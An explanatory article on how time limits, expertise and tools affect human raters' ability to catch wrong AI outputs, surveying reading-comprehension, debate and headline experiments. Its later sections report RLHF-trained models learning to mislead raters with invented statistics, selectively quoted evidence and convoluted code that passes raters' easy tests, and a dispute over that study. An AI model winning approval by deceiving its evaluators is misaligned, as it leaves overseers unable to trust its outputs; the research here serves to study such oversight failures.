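# How time limits, expertise and tools affect whether human raters are fooled by AI outputs

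## What human raters do and what it means to fool one

Human raters judge the outputs of AI models, either to train the models or to find out how good they are. A rater might pick the better of two answers to a medical question, mark a sentence as accurate or inaccurate, or decide whether a computer program does what the customer asked for. Raters make mistakes when they judge work in a hurry or outside their own subject. Researchers have paid particular attention to cases where a rater is fooled, meaning that the rater approves an answer that is wrong but convincing. They have tested how much raters benefit from more time, more knowledge of the subject and better tools.

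Most rating is contract work. OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI to rate answers for InstructGPT, one of its early models, and chose them by a screening test, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of such judgments, three to five people rated each sample independently. Its raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of a small contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks.

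AI models now supply many of the ratings, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and that people remain essential for establishing the right answer. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material but does not specify how much of it came from people. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, quotes Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, which states that hired workers still do preference selection and safety evaluation.

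### From a verdict to a training signal

Developers use ratings to change a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They begin with a language model that can already follow instructions, and raters compare its outputs. Paying people to look at every output produced during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs raters would prefer. They then adjust the first model until its outputs score highly with the reward model.

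The usual recipe for the reward model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out for statisticians, rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

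Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula does not account for whether an answer is true, so if raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher. Even a careful rater's choice does not show that an answer is correct, because both answers in a pair may be wrong and, as Lambert points out, the choice then records only which one was better.

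In the last step, training maximizes the language model's expected score from the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model may find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. But the penalty only limits how far training can move the model. If raters tend to favor a certain kind of wrong answer and the reward model has learned that preference, training still pushes the language model toward such answers.

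### What is correct, what raters approve and what the reward model predicts

An output may be correct or incorrect, and a rater with limited resources may or may not approve it. The reward model also gives it a score, which estimates the rater's verdict. These three results can disagree, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) bases its analysis on the distinction between them. In that study, time-limited raters judged the outputs of models from before and after RLHF.

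The gap between the reward model and the raters is less troubling than the gap between the raters and the truth. When an output scores well but is plainly bad, a person who looks at it will reject it, and the developers will learn that the reward model needs repair. The second gap is harder to notice because the developers who spot-check the outputs are people too, and the same answers may fool them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a case in which raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which on a flat image looked the same as reaching for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that under certain conditions, when raters see only part of what happened, RLHF is guaranteed to produce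 a model that makes its performance look better than it is, makes extra effort to impress, or both.

Researchers decide whether a rater is wrong by comparing her verdict with a gold label, which takes more resources to produce than ordinary rating allows. For QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, the gold label combines the answers of three to five people who had no time limit. For APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took their gold labels from high-quality human raters, who marked sentences by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. Gold labels are too expensive to collect for every output in training, so researchers also need other ways to judge outputs. Because people make them, gold labels can also be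 wrong. Tests can miss a bug and a panel can agree on a mistake, and a rater who judges correctly is then marked wrong.

Two rates measure a rater's accuracy against gold labels. The **false positive rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the rater approves as correct. The **evaluation error rate** is the share of all outputs on which the rater's verdict differs from the gold label. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong. Raters with a false positive rate of 30% approve 120 wrong answers, and raters with a rate of 48% approve 192. The evaluation error rate also counts the right answers that raters reject. If they reject 5% of the 600 right answers, or 30, in both cases, the evaluation error rate is 15% in the first case and 22.2% in the second.

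| | False positive rate 30% | False positive rate 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 120 | 192 |
| Right answers rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Evaluation error rate | 15.0% | 22.2% |
| All answers approved | 690 | 762 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 17.4% | 25.2% |

A developer who saw only that approvals rose from 69% to 76% would conclude that the model had improved, even though the number of right answers stayed at 600.

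Neither the false positive rate nor the evaluation error rate is enough alone. A rater who rejects every answer has a false positive rate of zero but an evaluation error rate of 60%. Approving every answer lowers the evaluation error rate to 40% but lets every error through. The bottom line of the table is the share of approved answers that are wrong, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) call false trust in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. It depends on how good the model is as well as on the rater. If the rater in the left-hand column judged a better model, with only 100 wrong answers in 1,000, the wrong share of what she approves would fall from 17.4% to 3.4%, though she would be no harder to fool.

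### A hard question and a persuasive wrong answer

Persuadability here means how readily a rater approves a wrong output because of how it is presented, beyond the errors that the question's difficulty would cause anyway. Suppose a rater has three minutes to check which of two delivery dates a long contract specifies, and she can't find the clause. If she guesses, she will approve the wrong date about half the time without having been persuaded. If approval rises to 70% when the same wrong date comes with a paragraph that quotes an unrelated clause and draws a neat conclusion from it, the presentation accounts for the additional 20 percentage points.

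A high false positive rate alone does not show that the outputs persuaded raters, because the questions may just have been hard. To isolate persuasion, a study has to keep the rater and the question the same and change only the output, either from a plain wrong answer to a persuasive one or from no output to a wrong one. This is difficult because a rater who has already judged a question cannot judge it again without being influenced by the first attempt.

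Researchers deal with this problem in different ways. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned people to see an AI model's answer alone or with one of several kinds of explanation. Four of the eight questions were the same for everybody, so differences on those four could not come from the questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had each participant answer 30 questions alone, then discuss five of them with an AI advisor and answer those five again. The advisor argued for an assigned answer, which could be true or false. Comparing the answers before and after directly detects over-reliance, which is when a person accepts an AI system's wrong answer but would have done better alone. In one of the experiments, some participants got only a hint naming the supposedly correct option. People may defer to an AI system without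 hearing any argument, and comparing the hint with the conversation separates this deference from the effect of the argument. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used outputs generated to differ in assertiveness and complexity to test whether these changed how people judged errors.

The same comparison must also cover right answers. An explanation that raises approval of right and wrong answers equally makes raters more trusting but no better at judging, whereas one that raises approval of only the right answers helps them judge, however persuasive it sounds.

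Difficulty and persuasion are related, because someone who already knows the answer is unlikely to be persuaded of a wrong one. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose exam problems that their participants mostly could not solve, so that the explanation would matter. This measures persuasion cleanly among people who cannot check the answer, but it may overstate the danger for raters who can.

### Three remedies and how researchers test them

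More time should let raters read the whole passage or retrace every step instead of skimming. Expertise should help them recognise a false step quickly and know where errors usually hide. Tools should let them run a program or read a source instead of having to infer what it does or says. All three clearly matter for hard questions. Their effect on persuasion is less clear, since a rater with an extra hour may spend it on a well-made argument for the wrong answer.

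Real raters have often lacked time or relevant expertise. Workers who rated Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which relied on reporting by Bloomberg. Contractors who rated Gemini could skip questions far outside their expertise until Google reportedly told their employer to stop allowing it, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Paying raters by the item makes matters worse, because they earn more per hour if they check less carefully.

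The most direct test keeps the outputs fixed and varies how long raters may spend on each judgment or which tools they have. Jain and colleagues, for example, had some raters check sentences with their own online research and gave others material from an AI fact-checking assistant. If researchers assign raters to these conditions at random, any reliable difference in error rates comes from the difference in time or tools. Because the outputs are fixed, however, such an experiment cannot show what a model would learn to write if its developers trained it against the better-equipped raters.

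To test whether training on ratings itself makes wrong answers more convincing, researchers keep the raters and their limits the same and compare the model's outputs from before and after training. The trained model may make its errors on different and harder questions, so Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong.

Expertise is difficult to assign at random, so researchers compare existing groups and must accept that experts may also differ from other raters in patience or motivation. A well-known version is sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the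 model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. If a task already has trustworthy gold labels, those can replace the experts.

Records from practice come from people who check work for a living, such as scientific referees and code reviewers. These records show how many hours checking takes when something depends on the result, which a ten-minute experiment cannot show. They usually lack a count of the errors the checkers missed, because nobody knows about those errors. Experimenters can get such a count by planting errors in the work and seeing how many the checkers miss.

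Researchers can combine raters' error rates with the hours they spend checking to estimate the cost of a verdict with a given reliability. These calculations add no new observations, and a poorly supported assumption about how checking time grows with task length can change the estimate by a factor of several. Researchers still need them for work that takes an expert days to check, because a full experiment with many raters would be very expensive.

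## Reading-comprehension experiments with short, long and no time limits

Reading-comprehension questions suit the study of time limits because the passage contains everything a person needs to answer them. A wrong answer most likely means the person did not read enough of it. Much of this research uses questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Each question has four options. The passages are mostly science fiction stories and average about 5,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process).

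Five people answered each question under a time limit. They read the question and the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords. After the passage disappeared, they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. The people whose answers became the gold labels read the whole passage first, and took 50 to 60 minutes to read it and answer its 20 questions.

Pang and colleagues call a question hard if most of the readers with a short time limit chose a wrong option, and 49.9% of the 6,737 questions were hard. They then had three new people answer each of 367 questions without a time limit. The majority answer was correct on 93.5% of these questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones among them.

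The even split between hard and easy questions partly reflects how the questions were written. Writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right, so hurried readers would probably do better on questions written without this incentive. The hurried readers were not just guessing, though. If all five had picked options at random, most of them would have been wrong on about 90% of the questions.

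None of these readers saw an AI model's answer or any argument for a wrong option. The results therefore measure how hard the questions are for someone in a hurry and don't show how easily readers are persuaded. Difficulty also contributed to errors by the raters whom Wen and colleagues gave three minutes per QuALITY question.

### Ninety seconds, two minutes and five minutes

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, added arguments for the answer options. They kept two options for each question, the right one and a tempting wrong one, and hired 14 writers to argue for one or the other in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the passage. Writers earned five times as much for persuading someone to choose a wrong answer as for persuading someone to choose a right one.

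The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After reading the question, they had 90 seconds with the passage. One condition showed them only the passage, another added quotations for both options, and the last added both the quotations and the arguments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, split by how the researchers had chosen the wrong option.

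| What the judges saw | Wrong option had misled hurried readers | Careful readers had found it the most tempting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 70.2 | 62.5 | 68.0 |
| Passage and quotations | 74.0 | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| Passage, quotations and arguments | 71.2 | 67.7 | 71.7 |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which Parrish and colleagues interpret as no clear effect. Because the judges saw a case for each option, the experiment cannot show how they would have treated a persuasive wrong answer on its own. Presentation still seems to have mattered, since judges became 1.2 points more likely to choose an option for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

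In a pilot with a smaller group of judges, the researchers also varied the time limit. They began with 60 seconds and raised the limit to 90 for half of the second round, because several judges complained that they could not finish reading the arguments. In the last round, half of the questions had a limit of 90 seconds and half had 120. Accuracy hardly changed, and it was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. The comparison between 60 and 120 seconds is weaker evidence, because those limits applied in different rounds and both judges and writers had gained practice in between.

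Raising the time limit in the main experiment could not do much for average accuracy, because most judges never reached it. The median judge submitted an answer after 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the condition. Judges earned a small fee per question and a larger bonus for each correct answer, so a judge who was stuck had reason to guess and move on.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, gave judges five minutes. Writers composed replies to the original arguments, and 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, gave one verdict before seeing the replies and one after, with the option to abstain. With the passage and the quotations alone, 74.8% of first verdicts were correct, 17.1% were wrong and the rest were abstentions. With the arguments, 72.8% were correct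 and 20.4% were wrong. The replies made almost no difference, and the researchers found no clear effect of the arguments after allowing for chance.

These judges had been selected for skill and had more than three times as much time as the workers in the earlier experiment, yet they answered only a slightly higher share of questions correctly. Paying them to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure reduced wrong verdicts to between 13% and 14%. But they abstained on 20% to 26% of the questions, and the ratio of right to wrong verdicts improved only a little without arguments and somewhat more with them.

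### Why a second minute may add so little

A QuALITY story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, according to Bowman and colleagues, so a judge who starts at the beginning covers 3% to 7% of it in one minute and 7% to 13% in two. If the answer depends on a single sentence that could be anywhere in the story, and the judge guesses between two options when she has not reached it, the second minute raises her expected accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points. If she has to combine two sentences from unrelated places, the second minute adds less than one point.

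Real judges do better than this because they search for keywords and skip ahead. But these shortcuts probably help most early on. Once a judge has looked up the obvious names, she has to follow the plot, and another 30 seconds is far too short for that.

Bowman and colleagues supply a measurement at five minutes, which is enough for a sixth to a third of a story. Their four participants, working without help, answered 48.6% of the questions correctly. This looks worse than the judges with 90 seconds, but those judges chose between two options and these participants among four. A rough correction makes the results comparable by treating every answer as either known or guessed:

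share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Time with the passage | Who answered | Accuracy | Chance | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | Individual judges (Parrish and colleagues) | 62.5–70.2% | 50% | 25–40% |
| 5 minutes | Individual participants (Bowman and colleagues) | 48.6% | 25% | 31% |
| 5 minutes | Weighted vote of four (Bowman and colleagues) | 50.0% | 25% | 33% |
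| No limit | Majority vote of three (Pang and colleagues) | 93.5% | 25% | 91% |

The questions and the people differed across rows, so small gaps in the last column aren't meaningful, but the jump in the bottom row is too large for those differences to explain. People knew about a third of the answers when they had five minutes, and nearly all of them when they had time to read the story. Pooling the opinions of four people who had not read the story did not make up for not reading it.

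One other participant in that experiment answered 89% of the questions correctly in the same five minutes, but the researchers left this person out of their results. They thought the participant was an unusually fast reader, though they could not fully rule out cheating. A single case proves little, but this one is consistent with the time limit mattering mainly because it restricts how much of the story people can read.

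The participants also worked with an AI chat assistant that had the whole story. Still limited to five minutes, they scored 76.8%, well above both their own unaided score and the assistant's best score of 66.9%. The weighted vote of the four rose to 86.0%. They asked the assistant for quotations containing the answer, or searched the story for distinctive words it had mentioned, so they spent their time on the relevant parts. This worked better for factual questions than for questions of interpretation, on which the assistant tended to make things up.

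This kind of help also introduces errors. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, even though nobody had instructed or trained the assistant to mislead. Even at the highest possible confidence, the vote was wrong 12% of the time.

### Judges with time but without the text

If extra time helps people because it lets them read the text, it should help much less when they can't see the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested judges who never saw the story. The judges exchanged messages with people who had read it and who could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

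In consultancy, a judge questioned a single consultant, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. In a debate, two people argued for opposite answers. Most of these advocates were members of New York University's debate team. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round lowered her leaderboard score by a few hundredths of a point. This penalty was small enough that another round was worthwhile if she expected it to raise the probability she assigned to the right answer from 80% to 83%.

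Judges chose the right answer in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. That is only 10 points less than if they had guessed at random, even though the conversation could be any length.

Judges did not rush the consultancies, which lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates. Consultants also revealed more of the story (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet judges were less accurate in consultancies than in debates. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. More questions could have helped only if the judge had known what to ask for. Haste played a larger part in debates, where a quarter of the mistakes came from judges who stopped after one round, before anyone had a chance to expose a lie.

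AI consultants fooled judges less often at the time. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, argued for a wrong answer, because it lied badly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made a later version more convincing by generating 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most likely to persuade. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%, but judges struggled when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

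Khan and colleagues also let some judges question the debaters while others only read a finished transcript. Both groups were equally accurate. Using AI models as judges let the researchers test many consultants of different skill. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, because selecting among drafts improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. In debates, greater persuasiveness on both sides made the judges more accurate. That result depends on the judges being able to trust that quotations were authentic. Otherwise, a debater defending a wrong answer could make up a different story.

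### Experiments that assign time at random

The comparison between five minutes and no limit combines studies with different participants. Psychologists have isolated the effect of time better in experiments with news headlines, by randomly choosing which participants had to hurry. Headlines take only seconds to read and these experiments supplied no text to check them against, so extra time mostly let people think again about what they already knew.

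In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge headlines within seven seconds while doing a distracting mental task. These people could then revise their answers with no time limit, and a separate group had no limit from the start. People believed more false headlines in their hurried answers than in their revised ones, and more than the unhurried group did. Belief in true headlines did not change. Because the hurried answers combined a deadline with a distraction, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the deadline.

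Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, tested a time limit without a distraction. They randomly gave 760 people either six seconds or unlimited time to judge each of 32 headlines, half of them false. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it.

A time limit could raise the false positive rate by making people worse at distinguishing true from false, or by making them readier to call everything true. Sultan and colleagues found that it made people worse at the distinction but didn't change their general tendency to say "true" or "false". The limit was mild, since people in a pilot without a deadline had typically taken 6.9 seconds.

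The most recent of these experiments is reported in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026). The researchers sent news items to the phones of 110 people three times a day for two weeks. Some items were genuine or paraphrased, and others contained misinformation inserted by GPT-4. Participants had either seven seconds or unlimited time, assigned at random, to read an item, and they always had unlimited time to judge it.

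The reading limit led participants to rate false items 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale, but barely changed their ratings of true items. Without a limit, they rated true items 1.09 points higher than false ones, and the limit reduced this gap by a quarter. Unlimited time to decide did not make up for the limited reading time.

In all three experiments, people recognised fewer false headlines when they had to hurry. Time pressure also made them less accurate on true headlines in the study by Sultan and colleagues, but made little difference in the other two. The effects were modest. Removing a six-second limit improved performance by about three percentage points, a small fraction of what people gain when they can read a whole story. The two gains reflect different uses of time, because someone who sees only a headline can use an extra minute only to search their memory.

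None of the experiments with stories or headlines randomly gave raters either a few minutes or an hour to evaluate the same misleading AI answer about a long text. Such a trial would show how much raters still benefit from reading the text when they see a persuasive wrong answer from the start.

### Why slow answers are often less accurate

Recording how long raters take and checking whether the slower answers are better is less expensive than running such trials, but it can make extra time look harmful. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), 136 people each judged ten genuine and ten AI-generated images of the kind that customers submit in disputes, such as photographs of damaged cars and spoiled food. The fastest fifth of the answers, with a median time of 12 seconds, were 72.0% correct. Accuracy fell steadily to 60.6% in the slowest fifth, which had a median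 time of 123 seconds.

Participants chose these times themselves. They answered quickly when something in an image gave it away and kept looking when they found nothing, so the slow answers came disproportionately from difficult images. Tan and colleagues interpret a long response time as a sign that the person cannot decide whether the image is real. Some of the images may have been impossible to judge however long people looked. For the two image generators that were hardest to detect, people recognised only about half of the fakes, and the experiment did not let them zoom in.

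Extra time can help on every item and still appear to do harm if raters spend it mainly on hard items. Suppose that after ten seconds a rater is right about 80% of easy images and 55% of hard ones, and that another minute would raise either figure by five percentage points. If she answers the easy images after ten seconds and spends the extra minute on the hard ones, her accuracy will be 80% for fast answers and 60% for slow ones. If a manager told her to hurry because of these figures, her accuracy on hard images would fall to 55%.

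Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between judges' average time and their accuracy, but this doesn't show that extra time is unhelpful. Some slow judges may have been careful, while others may have been weak readers who needed longer to understand as much. Their results could cancel out even if every judge would have benefited from more time. The pilot with different time limits is better evidence that an extra half-minute does little, because the researchers, not the judges, set the limits.

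## Experiments in which a model is trained against limited raters

The experiments described so far measured how well people judge a fixed set of answers. In RLHF, the ratings also change what the model writes next, so mistakes that raters overlook may become more common.

### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks by having raters judge outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, a model chose between the right answer to a QuALITY question and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a Python program to solve an APPS problem. Both models were small. Llama-2-7B learned the reading task by imitating 531 answers with arguments that Michael and colleagues had collected, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned the programming task from 2,148 reference programs.

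For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific model was trained on verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories. Khan and colleagues had collected these verdicts without a time limit. The general model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two AI models and pick the better answer.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. Because raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem, meaning the two that the untrained model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, and higher than the 0.49 between actual correctness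 and the verdicts.

The raters were 35 readers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 programmers who were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did poorly in a practice round, including readers who simply agreed with the model. The results therefore come from people who were probably more careful than average and were paid more for correct verdicts.

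Raters did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and no rater judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only 75% and 100% counted as approval, so an unsure rater counted as rejecting the output.

### Approval without improvement

The researchers sampled 250 questions per task. Training barely changed how often the models were right, yet raters approved more of their outputs and made more mistakes.

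| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An evaluation error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, since the readers were choosing between two options.

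The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong option, so both versions of the model chose the same answer and only their arguments differed. The increase of about 24 percentage points therefore measures persuasion and not difficulty. The programming result is harder to interpret because two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different bugs, and some of the 18-point increase may come from bugs that are harder to find however the code is written.

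The size of these increases is uncertain because each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error for an increase is roughly 13 points either way. There is stronger evidence that error rates rose at all. They rose for 71% of the readers with the task-specific reward model, 76% of those with the general one and nine of the ten programmers, although the result for so few programmers only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

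### How the trained models fooled raters

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. After training, the invented evidence fitted the model's answer. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up economic statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. At other times it quoted real sentences that seemed to support the wrong option, so a rater who looked them up would have found them in the passage.

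The arguments also became more consistent. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which raters noticed. The trained model argued for the same option throughout, and its faulty reasoning about causes was subtler.

After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, even though the model had never seen them.

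In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, and a rater found a missing condition just by reading the code. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 32.6%. The rater could not follow this program but approved it after it passed all three tests the rater wrote. As another shortcut, raters looked for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of those lines.

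Raters were often confident when they were wrong. Training the model led more raters on the reading task to approve wrong answers with 100% confidence. The programmers were more cautious and mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically, by checking the model's internal activity for signs of deception. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

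### Raters who used nearly all their time

Carelessness does not explain the results. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers had 600 seconds and spent an average of 540 on programs from the untrained model and 558 on programs from the trained one. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, and more varied ones.

Raters who used all their time might have done better with more, but the experiment can't show how much better. With another half-hour, a programmer might have understood the code, or might have written more easy tests and become surer of a wrong verdict. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study raters of different ability. Because time, skill and tools were all fixed, the experiment measures only how much harder the model's training made the raters' job.

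The researchers also used the same method to train models on actual correctness, so a convincing mistake earned no reward. They used the gold label for reading and all the APPS tests for programming, and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions. These models became more accurate. Raters' approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. The reading model was not rewarded for arguing well, so its arguments were generally weak and often left raters unsure. On programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

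### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a consequence of standard RLHF. A year later, at the same conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup had caused much of the effect. They had planned to build on the experiment but became suspicious when they reran the original code and the resulting model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

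The code cut every story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the whole story, GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so its judgment is reasonably trustworthy here.

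The reward models received even less information, only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story. The language model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could not distinguish good guesses from bad ones, so training could only improve how the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models and replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

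The critics' own control run does not support their conclusion that missing information was the only reason the model learned to win reward without being right. In that run, they kept the new model and instructions but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so something else they had changed must also have mattered. They lacked the computing power to find out what, since each run with full stories took eight data-center processors about three days.

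Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, though that model had not seen the stories either. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found flaws in that experiment too. Its code cut off the description of roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

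Wen and colleagues replied that they had designed the reward models to be flawed in order to simulate flawed supervision, and that they had neither instructed the models to deceive people nor directly rewarded deception. They said that hiding the story from the reward model simulated raters who have no time to check a long article, and that judges in earlier experiments had not seen the stories either. They also said that widely used training software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. They accept that people may disagree about what separates intended from unintended deception, but stand by their claim.

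This reply is only partly convincing. The judges in those earlier experiments could not read the story, but they had other help, such as software that checked whether a quotation was real. Wen and colleagues' raters could read the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to represent. As the critics point out, the original paper did not mention that the stories had been shortened or that the reward model had no access to them.

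The dispute is about what caused the models to write misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that standard RLHF would produce an effect as large as the reported one. Their doubt is well founded for the reading task. But they did not repeat the study with human raters, and a fault in the training code does not change how the original raters responded. People who had three minutes and could see the passage approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, and programmers who could run the code approved 48% of the wrong programs.

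Nobody appears to have shown the corrected model's answers to human raters. It was still wrong 28% of the time, and those errors could be just as convincing as the original model's. If raters approved 70% of those errors, about 20 of every 100 answers would be both wrong and approved, compared with about 35 for the original model after training.

### Why a check can lose value during training

A model can win more approval by being right more often or by making mistakes that raters don't catch. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and raters approve every program that passes a few simple tests. At first, 30 programs are correct, 20 are wrong but pass, and 50 fail. Training discourages the failures. The table shows the results if 20 of the failing programs become correct, and if the same 20 stay wrong but pass.

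| | Before training | 20 failures become right | 20 failures become wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong but pass | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Fail | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Approved | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 28.6% | 40.0% | 57.1% |
| Share of approved programs that are wrong | 40.0% | 28.6% | 57.1% |

Approval rises to 70 either way, and the false positive rate rises too. The false positive rate rises even if the model has only improved, because the model makes fewer of the mistakes that raters used to catch, so the mistakes they miss make up a larger share of its errors.

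A model is more likely to learn whichever is easier, answering correctly or persuading raters. A model that sees a tenth of a story can seldom work out the right answer, but it can learn to argue better. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story, the model could work out the right answer, and accuracy rose. Similarly, a model given a programming problem that is too hard for it can't find a correct solution but may find one that passes easy tests.

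The model adapts to the checks that raters have the time and tools to make. The raters' false positive rate was 29.6% on programs from the untrained model and 47.9% on programs from the model trained against a reward modeled on their habits. The same people rated both sets, with ten minutes and the ability to run code each time. Measurements on fixed outputs can therefore overestimate how well a check will work once training has rewarded the model for passing it.

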